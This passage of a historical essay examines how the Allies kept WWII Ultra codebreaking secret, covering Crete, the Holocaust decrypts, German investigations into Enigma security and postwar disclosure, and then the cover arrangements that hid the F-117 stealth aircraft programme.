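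Freyberg had ordered the local commander to strengthen the airfield defences on 3 May, before the detailed signals arrived. Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, found that nothing significant changed in the 17 days before the attack. Only 620 of the 7,702 New Zealanders in the sector were in position for the immediate defence of the airfield, along with about 370 RAF men, marines and naval airmen. Stubbs is a former RAF officer who thinks the army made scapegoats of the airmen, but the order and the numbers do not depend on that view.

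Commanders did not always follow the rule, which Paul Freyberg said only London could relax. On 16 May his father circulated a report that closely followed the signal of 13 May. Bennett, a Bletchley officer who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg, thought the resemblance alarming because Germans who captured a copy might have recognised their own plan. General Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece a few weeks earlier, and Bennett found no evidence that anyone had stopped him from doing so. But Hinsley told Paul Freyberg that the rules were, if anything, stricter in early 1941 than later, when more reconnaissance flights and prisoners could provide cover. Lenihan thinks the system was a muddle. Churchill and Menzies apparently did not know that Wavell had told Freyberg the true source.

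Freyberg's messages are also hard to reconcile with his son's account. Paul Freyberg says that Wavell's refusal convinced his father that Crete would fall. Yet on 16 May the general told Wavell that his men would "give excellent account of ourselves" and that he trusted they would hold the island with the navy's help. He may have been trying to sound more confident than he was.

The historian Beevor (1991) instead argues that Freyberg misunderstood Ultra and expected the main invasion to come by sea. Bennett defended him against this charge. In any case, the signal of 13 May had forecast 10,000 seaborne troops, enough to make most generals worry about a landing by sea. Only two battalions set out by sea, and neither landed as planned.

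Even if Wavell did forbid the move, other mistakes did more to lose the airfield. Ian McGibbon describes several in NZHistory's *The Controversies*. The battalion commander on Hill 107 pulled back because he wrongly believed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. The two neighbouring battalions had orders to counter-attack if the Germans gained a foothold, but they did not. Their brigadier stayed at a headquarters well away from the fighting.

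Moving men to Maleme could also have opened a gap elsewhere. One proposal was to bring Greek troops from Kastelli, fifteen miles to the west. On the first day those troops killed or captured an entire detachment of 72 paratroops. Lenihan argues that without them the Germans would have landed there unopposed and later attacked Maleme from the west. So the rule on Ultra probably made Freyberg more reluctant to move his troops, but it is much less likely to have caused his defeat.

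The cover story may have done more harm by making the intelligence harder to judge. Bletchley's air section wrote the summary of 13 May as if it came from German documents that an agent had obtained in Athens. The summary mixed the contents of decrypts with estimates, and Freyberg had no way to tell them apart. During the battle, some signals did not reach him. One of 21 May, which reported that the Germans could use Maleme airfield and had cleared the area west of it, was marked "General Freyberg not informed". Lenihan attributes another signal's delay to mundane causes, so secrecy may not explain this one either.

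### The police messages of 1941

German police battalions followed the army into the Soviet Union in June 1941, shot Jews and other civilians, and radioed the totals to Berlin. Benson's *SIGINT and the Holocaust*, an article for an NSA journal, lists some of the figures that the British decrypted in July and August: 1,153 Jews shot at Slonim, 3,600 people executed near Minsk, and 4,200 Jews shot in a single operation by a special task force. A summary of 7 August put the total for the central sector alone at 30,000. According to JTA's *Expert on Nazi War Criminals Says British Knew as Early as July*, the British official history counts at least seven decrypts with details of mass shootings in that sector between 18 July and 30 August.

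The police used hand ciphers, which the British had been reading since 1938. These were simpler than Enigma, so the decrypts were not strictly Ultra. But a German inquiry into one broken cipher could have led to questions about the others.

Churchill used the information anyway. In a radio speech on 24 August 1941, he said that German police troops were carrying out executions by the "scores of thousands", and added, "We are in the presence of a crime without a name." He neither said how he knew nor identified the victims as Jews. Benson thinks Churchill was clearly drawing on the decrypts that Menzies sent him every day.

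In September the police suddenly changed to a harder hand cipher, which defeated Bletchley for a time. Their commander, Kurt Daluege, also ordered his units to send information about the killings by courier instead of radio. The Independent dates a signal from Daluege to 13 September, twenty days after Churchill's speech. The timing is a reason to suspect that Churchill had given the secret away, but it isn't proof, because Daluege may have decided for himself that such figures were too dangerous to broadcast.

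It is hard to say what the British could have done with the decrypts if secrecy had not mattered. They had no army near enough to stop the shootings. They could have published the places, the numbers and the names of the units, or at least told more of their own officials. In August 1941 they made eight copies of the police decrypts, mainly for the Secret Intelligence Service and the military ministries. In January 1942 Roger Allen of the Foreign Office wrote that he supposed nobody would ever be able to establish the facts about the German occupation of Russia. By then Bletchley had been reading reports of the shootings for about six months. American intelligence services did not see the decrypts until the summer of 1943.

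More publicity might have made the scale of the murders clearer to the public, but the Allied governments had other evidence. During 1942 the Polish underground, the Czech intelligence services, the Red Cross and the Swedes reported on the murder of Europe's Jews. Decrypts revealed much less about the death camps than about the shootings. The camps' daily radio reports counted only prisoners whom the SS had registered for forced labour, so they left out most of the Jews sent there, whom the SS murdered on arrival.

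Secrecy had a more definite effect on the war-crimes trials. British and American staff at Nuremberg received the police decrypts but, for security reasons, could not use them. Benson adds that the prosecutors hardly needed them to prove their case. Some of the information seems to have reached investigators without its source being identified. The novelist John le Carré, who hunted war criminals for British military intelligence after the war, recalled carrying a thick handbook of German police units and commanders, and Benson has no doubt that its contents came from the decrypts. According to the *Independent*, the decrypts themselves stayed in storage until the 1980s, when officials used them as background for war-crimes charges. Germany had long since stopped using the ciphers, so the British were presumably hiding their methods from other countries.

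Benson also considers whether better use of intelligence could have led the Allies to bomb Auschwitz. Secrecy was a minor obstacle at most. Decrypts had identified Auschwitz as a large prison camp and industrial complex, and this information probably did not reach the American air planners in Italy. But they had aerial photographs of the complex, and newspapers had been reporting what happened there since 1942. The War Department in Washington rejected the idea in June 1944, saying that the raids were impractical and would take aircraft away from decisive battles.

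### When the Allies took the risk

The Allies sometimes decided that a target was worth the risk to their source. In May 1941 the Royal Navy sent three cruisers and four destroyers to capture the *München*, a German trawler that sent weather reports from north of Iceland. It carried an Enigma machine, and the British wanted its documents. Lenihan, drawing on the historian Hugh Sebag-Montefiore, finds no sign that they arranged any cover.

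A month later the Germans changed their Enigma settings, and Hinsley recommended capturing another weather ship, the *Lauenburg*. The Admiralty worried that a second capture so soon would make the Germans realise that the British were after codebooks. But U-boats were attacking the convoys Britain depended on, so the navy went ahead. It got the documents, again without using any cover.

By 1943 the British were more cautious than the Americans about acting on Ultra. U-boats on long patrols relied on tanker submarines, nicknamed milch cows, to refuel them at remote places in the Atlantic. German headquarters arranged these meetings by radio, so Allied codebreakers often knew the time and place. The US Navy wanted to attack them with aircraft from small escort carriers, which could reach the middle of the ocean. The Admiralty feared that repeated attacks in such remote places would persuade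 the Germans to change their cipher. Convoys would then lose the warnings that allowed them to steer around waiting U-boats.

The Americans had two good arguments for attacking the tankers. Sinking one would shorten the patrols of many other U-boats, and a carrier roaming the Atlantic gave the Germans a believable explanation for the aircraft that attacked them. American commanders went ahead, and on 12 June aircraft from the carrier *Bogue* sank U-118, a minelayer also serving as a tanker. Aircraft from the *Core* sank U-487 on 13 July, and aircraft from the *Card* sank U-117 on 7 August and U-460 on 4 October. Between May and August, shore-based aircraft sank five more tankers, four of them in the Bay of Biscay, where the Germans expected air patrols.

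Not all of these sinkings came from decrypts, but together they wrecked the refuelling system. The Germans kept using Enigma, so the gamble succeeded. That does not show the Admiralty was wrong to worry, because even if the attacks had carried a one-in-four chance of exposing the secret, it would most likely have stayed safe.

The killing of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was even harder to disguise. Yamamoto commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. In April 1943, American codebreakers read a message with the timetable for his visit on the 18th to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had an equally able replacement. The officer didn't think so, and Nimitz approved an attack.

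Sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, low over the sea, and met Yamamoto's aircraft almost exactly on time. They shot it down and killed him. The official explanation within the American forces was that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had reported his departure. American fighters flew further patrols in the area so that the first flight would look less unusual, and the US government kept quiet about the attack until Japan announced Yamamoto's death in May. The Japanese did not conclude that the Americans had read the message.

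The regulations that the Allies adopted for Europe a year later would have required the Americans to fly reconnaissance first. They had risked their best source on the Japanese navy to kill one admiral. Whether that was worth it depends on how much difference he made by 1943, when Japan was already losing ground in the Pacific.

### Why forgone uses are hard to count

No one has a reliable count of the chances the Allies gave up to protect Ultra. In many cases they could act and still keep the secret by sending a reconnaissance flight first as cover, which delayed the attack a little. If the crew failed to find a convoy in bad weather and it escaped, the records would show an unsuccessful search, but not necessarily that a commander had known where the convoy was and had decided not to attack without a sighting.

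Delays are just as difficult to trace. The army study in NSA records says that waiting for deliveries from a distant liaison unit may sometimes have prevented commanders from using Ultra in operations. Officers destroyed the messages after reading them, and a general had no reason to write down an order he had decided not to give. People outside the small circle of recipients could not complain about intelligence they did not know existed.

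Much intelligence also went unused for reasons other than secrecy. According to a summary of Hanyok (2012), a history of Allied communications intelligence and the Holocaust, the Allies never fully processed 85 to 90 per cent of the messages they intercepted. After the war they destroyed most of this unprocessed material. If a warning failed to reach a commander, the cause may have been a shortage of translators or a poor radio signal rather than a security rule.

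The secrecy also distorted later accounts. When Churchill wrote his war memoirs, the intelligence agencies objected to passages that might reveal Ultra. His draft on Crete said that intelligence reports had given "full and exact information of the German plan", but the published version was vaguer. Freyberg died before he could explain publicly what he had known or why he had not acted on it. Once Winterbotham's book appeared, defeated generals and their families could blame the secret for lost battles, and Churchill's critics could accuse him of letting people die to protect it. By then most of the people who could have corrected them had kept quiet for thirty years, and many readers first heard of Ultra through the false story about Coventry.

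## Why Germany did not find out, and how Ultra became public

Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and from January 1943 its whole navy, kept suspecting that the Allies were reading his signals. The navy investigated at least four times between 1941 and 1944. Each time its experts concluded that Enigma was safe, or at worst that the Allies had temporarily obtained some settings. They blamed the leaks on spies, radar or direction finding.

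### The evidence from Poland

The German army had better evidence that Enigma had been broken than the navy ever did. In the 1930s Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of Enigma's rotors and read German messages for several years. They passed their methods to Britain and France as war approached. After the conquest of Poland in 1939, the German army found decrypted German messages among captured papers. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA study that was secret until 2007, reports that captured Poles also said they had broken the machine, and that pay records showed remarkably large salaries for two mathematics students from Posen.

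The investigators did find that operators enciphered the setting for each message twice and sent the result at the start, a repetition that could help a codebreaker. The army changed this procedure in 1940. The Poles had built special machines to exploit the weakness, but the army's experts doubted that they had exploited it, because they thought this would have taken such a machine or a huge punched-card operation. The prisoners could not explain the method because they had never learned it, and the young mathematicians who had devised it were out of reach.

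Apparently nobody told the German navy. Meyer blames Hitler's 1940 order restricting the sharing of secrets, so the order helped to protect Ultra.

### Four suspicious cases in 1941

By September 1941 the British could read U-boat messages about 41 hours after the Germans sent them, with the help of documents and a machine captured that spring. Convoys began to slip past the U-boats' patrol lines, and Dönitz asked the Naval War Staff whether the cipher was safe. The staff replied that the British could not have broken it, but agreed to investigate. Before the investigation was finished, a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote meeting place, and Dönitz wrote that "either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved".

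The historian Timothy Mulligan described the inquiry in a 1985 article, which the Naval Submarine League has published in digest form. The staff examined four cases and reported on 24 October.

| What alarmed the navy | How the staff explained it |
|---|---|
| A British signal of 6 September showed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there | The boats had used their radios west of Spain, and one had sunk a Dutch tanker on the way |
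| A British submarine appeared at a refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands on 27 September | The British would have sent more than one submarine to an ambush, so this one was probably checking likely supply points |
| The British captured the supply ship *Gedania* and the submarine U-570 | Both crews had time to destroy the most important codebooks, and U-570's settings ran only to the end of October |
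| A British order of 17 September routed ships as if the British knew the U-boats' patrol areas | Sightings, air reconnaissance and skilful direction finding could have revealed the patrols |

None of these explanations was foolish, but the staff took the cases one at a time and asked whether anything other than codebreaking could account for each. With aircraft, agents and direction finding in use, there was always another possible cause. The staff would have found it harder to explain without codebreaking why three of the four cases fell in a single month, September, or why all 15 Allied convoys in October avoided the patrol lines. They could also have tested the cipher by using Enigma to arrange a fake U-boat meeting and seeing whether the British came.

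In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff studied the navy's surviving investigations and found flawed methods of this kind throughout. The investigators would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. Instead they blamed Allied agents and, most of all, superior radar and location equipment.

### The fourth rotor

The inquiry did lead the navy to tighten security. The staff thought far too many offices could read U-boat traffic, which increased the risk of betrayal, so it restricted Triton, a new cipher for the Atlantic U-boats, to eight naval commands and six flotillas. The capture of U-570 also made the change to Triton more urgent.

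In February 1942, the navy added a fourth rotor to the machines using Triton. The rotor could sit in any of 26 positions, so Bletchley's existing Bombes had to search 26 times as many possibilities. Bletchley began reading the traffic again in December, but with occasional delays that largely ended only in late March 1943, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*.

The British used weather reports to start reading U-boat messages again. In October 1942, sailors from HMS *Petard* boarded the sinking U-559 and took its weather codebook, and two of them drowned. U-boat operators sent short weather reports with the fourth rotor set so that the machine worked like the old three-rotor model. With the codebook, codebreakers at Bletchley could guess the text of these reports, use it to find the settings of three rotors, and then try the 26 positions of the fourth.

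It is difficult to say how many ships were sunk because of the lost months. An unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare reports that two-thirds of convoys escaped detection in August and September 1942, when Bletchley could not read the traffic, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when it often could. Other things had changed by then, including the number of U-boats at sea.

### Radar, a spy's warning and the summer of 1943

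In January 1943, U-boats searched the North Atlantic routes to Britain for two and a half weeks without finding a convoy. German codebreakers were also reading Allied reports of U-boat positions, which were uncomfortably accurate. Dönitz asked Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who had concluded in 1941 that Enigma was secure, to investigate again.

Maertens pointed out that the Allies credited direction finding in their own reports. This was the cover story that the US Navy gave its own submarine hunters, and the Germans must have found it more convincing because they had obtained it by breaking a cipher. Papers seized from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Maertens also argued that some of the Allied estimates were too vague to have come from decrypts.

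On 2 February the Germans found a new kind of radar in a British bomber that had come down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect. Dönitz had no evidence yet that the Allies were using it against U-boats in mid-Atlantic, but an undetectable radar could explain almost any surprise.

Direction finding could not explain everything, because it can locate a transmitter only while it is sending. On 27 April Dönitz noted that the Allies suspected U-boats in exactly the area where none had used its radio for several days, and he called this disquieting. A few days later he dismissed Maertens, partly for other reasons. Maertens's successor, Ludwig Stummel, had been his chief of staff and gave the same assurances.

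The Admiralty had feared that attacks on tanker submarines that summer would expose Ultra, and they did make the Germans suspicious. According to Meyer, the German navy reviewed its meetings at sea and found that Allied forces had appeared at every one between 3 and 11 August. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a warning from a source in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading the orders to U-boats. Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on wartime codebreaking, quotes a version that describes the source as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the department.

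The navy's security staff answered that the Allies could not be reading its messages continuously, but might have taken cipher material from a sunken U-boat. They ordered a change of settings based on the keyword "Andromeda". Officers on the U-boats used such a keyword to alter the printed settings, so a captured list would be useless by itself. This was a sensible precaution against theft, but codebreakers who worked out the settings from the messages did not need the list.

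In March 1944 the Allies sank a supply submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting place in the Indian Ocean, without giving the Germans another explanation for how they had found it. The German navy then introduced special settings for each U-boat. By then its command accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but still believed they could only have done so by capturing or buying the settings. Later in 1944 it told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine. Within a few months he showed that a codebreaker who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but it was too late for them to make a difference.

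Separate keys for each submarine came into wide use in November 1944, and by February 1945 the U-boat command used them for nearly all its operational traffic. Bletchley solved only three of these keys, for brief periods. The staff expected to do better with more people and more Bombes, but the war ended before they had to try.

### Was it good security or German failure?

Ratcliff puts most of the blame on the way the Germans organised intelligence. Rival services ran their own codebreaking offices and shared little. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of her book, adds that one office might spend years on a system that another could already read. The navy's communications service was responsible for its ciphers and also judged whether they were safe. The Allies, by contrast, set up special teams to attack their own ciphers and look for mistakes.

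Meyer thinks the Germans had more doubts about Enigma than they admitted after the war. From 1943 they improved their simpler ciphers, spread Enigma traffic over many more keys and kept important orders off the radio. They sent the operational orders for the 1944 Ardennes offensive by courier. Yet they never stopped trusting the Lorenz machine, whose messages Bletchley was also reading. Meyer suspects they had heard some gossip about Enigma but none about Lorenz.

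He also warns that Enigma staying readable does not prove that the Allies' security rules worked, though Allied officials tended to assume it did. The Germans had known since 1939 that the Poles had read Enigma, and they missed or ignored several further hints. A prisoner in North Africa told them about a large joint British and American "park" of punched-card machines, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up. An improved rotor was ready for production in February 1943, but German officials put off adopting it because they still considered Enigma secure. If they had adopted it then, Allied secrecy about Ultra would have made no difference.

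### The Allies' own broken cipher

The Allies were also slow to realize that the enemy was reading their messages. The British and American navies used Naval Cypher No. 3 to arrange Atlantic convoys. A clerk turned words into numbers with a codebook, then disguised the numbers with figures from a long table. If clerks used the same stretch of the table for several messages, a codebreaker could compare the messages and remove the disguise. The Germans had reconstructed or obtained the codebook and needed only three such messages, sometimes two, to read part of the text.

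German decrypts revealed the position of up to 60 per cent of North Atlantic convoys between 1940 and 1943, according to the *Times Higher Education* review. But Weapons and Warfare says that German codebreakers solved only 5 to 10 per cent of their intercepts in time for Dönitz to act on them.

According to the same account, the British learned from Enigma decrypts in December 1942 that the Germans were reading the cipher. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a wartime US Navy history, reports that on the night of 18 February 1943 German headquarters abruptly shifted its U-boats within half an hour, and that they then attacked convoy ON 166 with great success. American codebreakers in Washington strongly suspected that the Germans had broken a cipher, but they could not prove it because they did not receive the orders that changed the convoys'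 routes and so could not compare them with the German messages.

In mid-May, the codebreakers got access to the convoy files and matched three German messages to particular Allied dispatches, which gave them the evidence they needed. The navies replaced the cipher on 10 June, about six months after the British had first found out that the Germans were reading it.

Testing and production caused part of the delay. The British had designed a better system by 1941, but the services tested it until March 1942 and then had to produce and distribute the materials. The US Navy history also cites a "natural reluctance" to order such an expensive change without certain proof. Even the replacement may not have been safe. The Americans believed they had shown in October and November 1943 that the Germans were reading some of it, though Weapons and Warfare says the Germans made no real progress.

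The Allies had an advantage over Dönitz's investigators because they could read German messages that repeated information from Allied messages. The Allies sent Ultra in ciphers that the Germans could not break, so German codebreakers were unlikely to find the contents of a decrypted Enigma message in Allied traffic.

### Who knew

Moscow knew about Ultra during the war, when most Allied officers had never heard of it, and long before the British public did. The Soviet agent at Bletchley was John Cairncross, a Scottish civil servant who worked in Hut 3 in 1942 and 1943. He passed decrypts about the German air force to Soviet intelligence before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. The British government was already sending Moscow some information from Ultra with the source disguised, but Cairncross supplied the original texts.

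He could easily have exposed Ultra to the Germans as well. Ratcliff estimates that they may eventually have read up to 70 per cent of the Soviet air force's messages. If a Soviet headquarters had repeated one of his decrypts too closely in a weak cipher, the Germans could have recognised their own words.

American voters did not know about the codebreaking either. In September 1944 General Marshall heard that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, might accuse Franklin Roosevelt of having had warning of the Pearl Harbor attack from decrypted Japanese messages. Marshall sent an officer in civilian clothes with a letter asking Dewey to keep codebreaking out of the campaign. When Dewey saw that he would have to promise secrecy, he stopped reading and handed the letter back. He accepted a second letter a few days later, on condition that he could keep it and discuss it with an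 adviser.

Marshall told Dewey that the Americans were still reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and that the Japanese ambassador's reports from Berlin were their main source on Hitler's intentions. He said Japan had changed its military attachés' code after American agents secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal, and that more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new code. Dewey did not mention the codebreaking in public, and he lost the election.

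Marshall had a strong case for secrecy, since a campaign speech could have deprived the Allies of an intelligence source while their armies were fighting. But the secrecy was also convenient for Roosevelt, because voters could not ask what he had known. It also meant he could not have defended himself with the decrypts, which most historians think contained no clear warning of an attack on Pearl Harbor. Marshall's letters became public in December 1945, during a congressional inquiry. In them, he had mentioned in passing that the Americans could read German codes too.

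Venona, the American project begun in 1943 to decrypt telegrams between Moscow and its officials abroad, stayed secret longest from the people who could do least about it. The Soviets used one-time pads, which nobody can break if each page is used only once, but their suppliers had printed some pages twice. In late 1946 the decrypts began to expose Soviet spies in the United States.

William Weisband, a linguist at the American codebreaking centre and a Soviet agent, told Moscow about the work by 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also worked for Moscow, saw its results in Washington from 1949. The Soviets could warn their agents, but they could not take back telegrams the Americans had already collected, so the codebreakers kept working on those until 1980. Some writers described parts of the project in the 1980s, but the US government did not publish the decrypts until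 1995, more than forty years after Moscow learned of the project.

### The orders of silence

British officials began planning to keep Ultra secret before the war in Europe was over. The *Instructions of 19 April 1945*, in the National Archives, told everyone cleared for Ultra never to reveal it, hint at it, or write or lecture about it. In July the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brought together the heads of British intelligence, advised that the existence of such intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed".

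The committee worried most about historians. Aldrich explains in *Policing the Past* (2004) that the Allies were capturing German records by the ton, and anyone who compared them with British records would see that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on agents. Officials therefore told selected historians about Ultra, made them sign a promise to disguise it, and set up a system for checking what they wrote. Aldrich calls the official histories the last deception operation of the war. *Procedure Governing the Release of Information from Captured Documents* barred everyone except British and American official historians from seeing the original documents for the time being.

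Churchill's memoirs raised a different problem, because he wanted to quote his wartime telegrams word for word. The codebreakers at GCHQ, as the Bletchley organisation was now called, feared that the Russians could compare the printed text with an intercepted message and use the match to decrypt other British traffic sent in the same cipher. Menzies raised this with Churchill over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed by the argument but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

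Churchill's files caused more trouble later. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025), a blog post that quotes government papers, describes how GCHQ checked the files after a historian sent secret material to the United States by mistake. GCHQ picked nine of 516 files at random and found wartime codeword papers in three. Officials eventually removed 55 documents. In 1963 they discovered that archivists who knew nothing of Ultra had already photographed another set for Churchill's son. The government asked the family's trust to hand over the sensitive papers, and officials discussed how to mark the gaps without attracting attention.

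### Why Britain gave way

By then other people were telling the story. Władysław Kozaczuk published a Polish account in 1967, but hardly anyone in the West noticed, and former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. Gustave Bertrand, who had run the French side of the work, supported the Polish claims in a 1973 book. In Britain, Donald McLachlan had to remove Ultra from his 1968 history of naval intelligence, where asterisks marked the cuts. According to Spear's, John Masterman persuaded a former pupil, the foreign secretary Alec Douglas-Home, to let him publish his 1972 account of how Britain had turned German spies into double agents.

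Philby did the British more harm, because his memoirs, published in 1968, made British intelligence look incompetent. Aldrich thinks the official history that Hinsley went on to edit was motivated by a strong wish to repair its reputation. Officials also had less time before wartime files opened. In 1960 they had expected a fifty-year rule to keep the files closed until at least 1989, but Parliament cut the period to thirty years in 1967.

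*The Rush to Transparency* (Schaefer, 2024) identifies three decisions by the British government that led to Ultra becoming public. The government commissioned the official history in 1971, after two years of discussion. In 1974 it acquiesced in the publication of Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, the first British book about the Enigma success, and decided to release the decrypts, with few exceptions. Prosecuting Winterbotham would have confirmed his story, and readers took him far more seriously than they had the Poles because he had helped to set up the wartime liaison units.

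According to Ghost Bombers, a website on wartime aviation, the first records released to the public archive were the signals Bletchley had sent to commanders in the field. Hinsley's first volume followed in 1979. Officials still refused to release anything that could help a present-day enemy. In *MT to Richard Latham*, a letter released in 2017, Margaret Thatcher insisted that the history must not reveal information harmful to current intelligence work.

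### Did Britain want others to keep using Enigma?

A popular explanation for the long silence about Ultra is that Britain wanted other governments to keep using Enigma and similar machines so that it could read their messages. Some versions add that Britain gave them captured Enigmas for this purpose.

The milder claim has some support. Enigma did remain in use in several countries after the war. A 1948 directive to official historians, quoted by Thin Pinstriped Line, gives two reasons for silence. The first is that future enemies who knew of the British successes would make sure Britain could not repeat them. That would apply equally to a government using Enigma or a completely different cipher. Neither reason mentions leaving machines in foreign hands or supplying them.

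The committee's second reason was that it did not want to give the Germans or Japanese an excuse for their defeat. After 1918 many Germans believed that traitors at home had betrayed an unbeaten army, and the Nazis exploited that myth. Michael Howard, who later wrote the official history of wartime deception, recalled that officials still worried about this in 1958.

Keeping Ultra secret could not have done much to mislead the Soviet Union, the most important target, because Cairncross had already given Moscow the decrypts. West Germany did not go back to Enigma, and its foreign ministry adopted a more secure machine. The secrecy was probably more useful against smaller governments, but it is hard to say how much Britain learned from them because of it.

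### Thirty years of incomplete history

Until the 1970s, historians explained Allied successes without mentioning Ultra, one of their main causes. Generals seemed to have guessed where the enemy would attack, and convoys to have avoided U-boats through radar, direction finding and luck. Some official historians knew about Ultra but had promised to keep it secret. Many others wrote in good faith from files that no longer contained the evidence. Aldrich says that much of the strategic and operational history of the war had to be rewritten after Ultra became public.

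The silence misled the Germans too. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted in a 1970 history that the Allies could not have read naval Enigma regularly. As Ratcliff recounts, he had often talked to his former enemies after the war, and they had assured him that the cipher was secure. He was sure they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph.

Secrecy also left gaps in the history of statistics and computing. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how Good, a pure mathematician, became a leading statistician. The change was hard to explain until he revealed in 1976 that he had worked as Alan Turing's assistant at Bletchley. Early histories of computing usually named the American ENIAC, completed in 1945, as the first electronic computer, because historians did not know about Colossus, which had been running at Bletchley since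 early 1944.

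## The F-117 in secret service, 1978–1988

The F-117 was harder to hide than an Ultra message, which an officer could burn after reading. The US Air Force had to hide aircraft about 20 metres long, eventually dozens of them, along with a runway, hangars and some 2,500 people. It based the unit in the Nevada desert, flew the F-117s only at night, and gave the unit another type of aircraft for outsiders to see.

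### From test model to squadron

The project grew out of heavy losses in Vietnam and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, where ground-based guns and missiles shot down many attacking aircraft. In 1976 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose Lockheed to build two small test aircraft under the code name Have Blue. Mahnken writes that they were almost undetectable by a range of radars, including real Soviet ones.

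The Air Force ordered the full-sized aircraft in November 1978 from the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive design shop in Burbank, California. The first F-117 flew 31 months later, on 18 June 1981. The engineers saved time by using parts from other aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990), the engines came from a Navy fighter, the navigation system from the B-52 bomber and the brakes from a business jet.

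The F-117 unit became operational in October 1983 with ten aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993). Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, wrote in *Skunk Works*, his memoir with Leo Janos, that the first squadron had eighteen aircraft and a few spares. Ten is more likely, because Lockheed delivered the first aircraft in mid-1982 and then built about eight a year.

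### How the shape worked, and what an enemy could do about it

Most radars send and receive from the same place, so they detect an aircraft by the energy that comes straight back. A rounded fuselage nearly always has some part facing the radar, and that part returns an echo. The F-117's flat panels reflected radar more like mirrors, and Lockheed angled them so that they would seldom face a radar squarely. This shaping accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the aircraft's echo, and absorbent materials for the rest, according to The War Zone's *The Stealthy F-117 Nighthawk Could Have Executed Nuclear Strikes*.

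The edges between panels scatter energy too. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate this in 1962, and the US Air Force translated his work in 1971. Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the Skunk Works, saw that Lockheed could use it to predict the echo of a whole aircraft. The Soviet military had neither classified the work nor used it (Richelson, 2013), so anyone in Moscow could have read some of the essential mathematics.

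The designers had to remove almost all of the aircraft's radar echo to greatly reduce the range at which radar could detect it. Radar energy spreads out on its way to the aircraft and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The detection range is therefore proportional to σ^(1/4), where σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy the aircraft sends back to the radar. To cut the range from 200 kilometres to 20, the designers would have to cut σ to one ten-thousandth.

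The F-117's radar echo was so small that it was easy to spoil, and a single dent could make the aircraft visible to radar. To open a service panel, mechanics had to remove the radar-absorbent material and then replace it exactly, smoothing uneven places with a special putty. Lockheed also wrote a computer program that planned a route around the most dangerous radars and turned the aircraft so that its least visible side faced them.

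An enemy who knew only that the aircraft existed could put more guns around likely targets and prepare for night raids. If he also knew its shape and materials, he could place receivers at a distance from the transmitter to catch some of the radar energy deflected by the panels. He could also build radars with longer wavelengths, against which shaping is less effective.

These countermeasures would have taken the Soviet Union years. The American estimate of 1985 was that it would remain vulnerable for at least another decade because its existing sensors and data processing were limited, its air defence network was enormous, its weapons development was slow, and it lacked sophisticated ranges for measuring radar echoes. Hiding the details of the F-117 could delay the work further.

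Keeping the F-117 secret preserved the chance of a surprise attack at the start of a war. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff from 1986, recalled in Rich's book that he had wanted the F-117 to destroy Soviet SA-5 and SA-10 anti-aircraft missiles so that other aircraft could reach targets deep inside the Soviet Union. He saw a great advantage in having "revolutionary airplanes that no one knew about". Surprise also protected the pilots. The F-117 carried no guns or air-to-air missiles and was not especially fast or agile, so a pilot the enemy detected had little chance of fighting his way out.

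### Hiding the unit

In the autumn of 1980 Major Al Whitley knocked on the door of Room 10 in the visiting officers' quarters at Nellis, an air base near Las Vegas. Colonel Bob Jackson opened it a few inches, asked for his identity card and shut it again. Jackson then let him in and asked whether he would postpone staff college and go back to flying the A-7, an attack aircraft that the Air Force was retiring. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, without talking it over with his wife.

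The first recruits were told that they would be testing electronics for the A-7. Their superiors told each man the truth when they judged him ready. Whitley waited several months before he saw drawings of the F-117 and a photograph of a test model. Outside the unit, only one officer at Nellis, a two-star general, knew its real purpose.

The A-7 was good cover because anyone watching the unit closely would have seen real training. Its cockpit resembled the one planned for the F-117, so the pilots could spend about six months practising the kinds of flights they would later make in the F-117.

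Early in 1984 the pilots took their A-7s to Kunsan air base in South Korea to rehearse a deployment of the F-117, and someone deliberately leaked a rumour that the A-7s carried atomic devices that hid them from radar. The devices were old napalm canisters painted black, with a flashing red light and a label reading "Reactor Cooling Fill Port". Military police made the runway crews turn their backs as the aircraft passed, or lie on the ground with their eyes closed. Whitley thought the deception worked, but he gave no evidence. The story was an odd choice, because anyone who believed even part of it would have connected the unit with evading radar.

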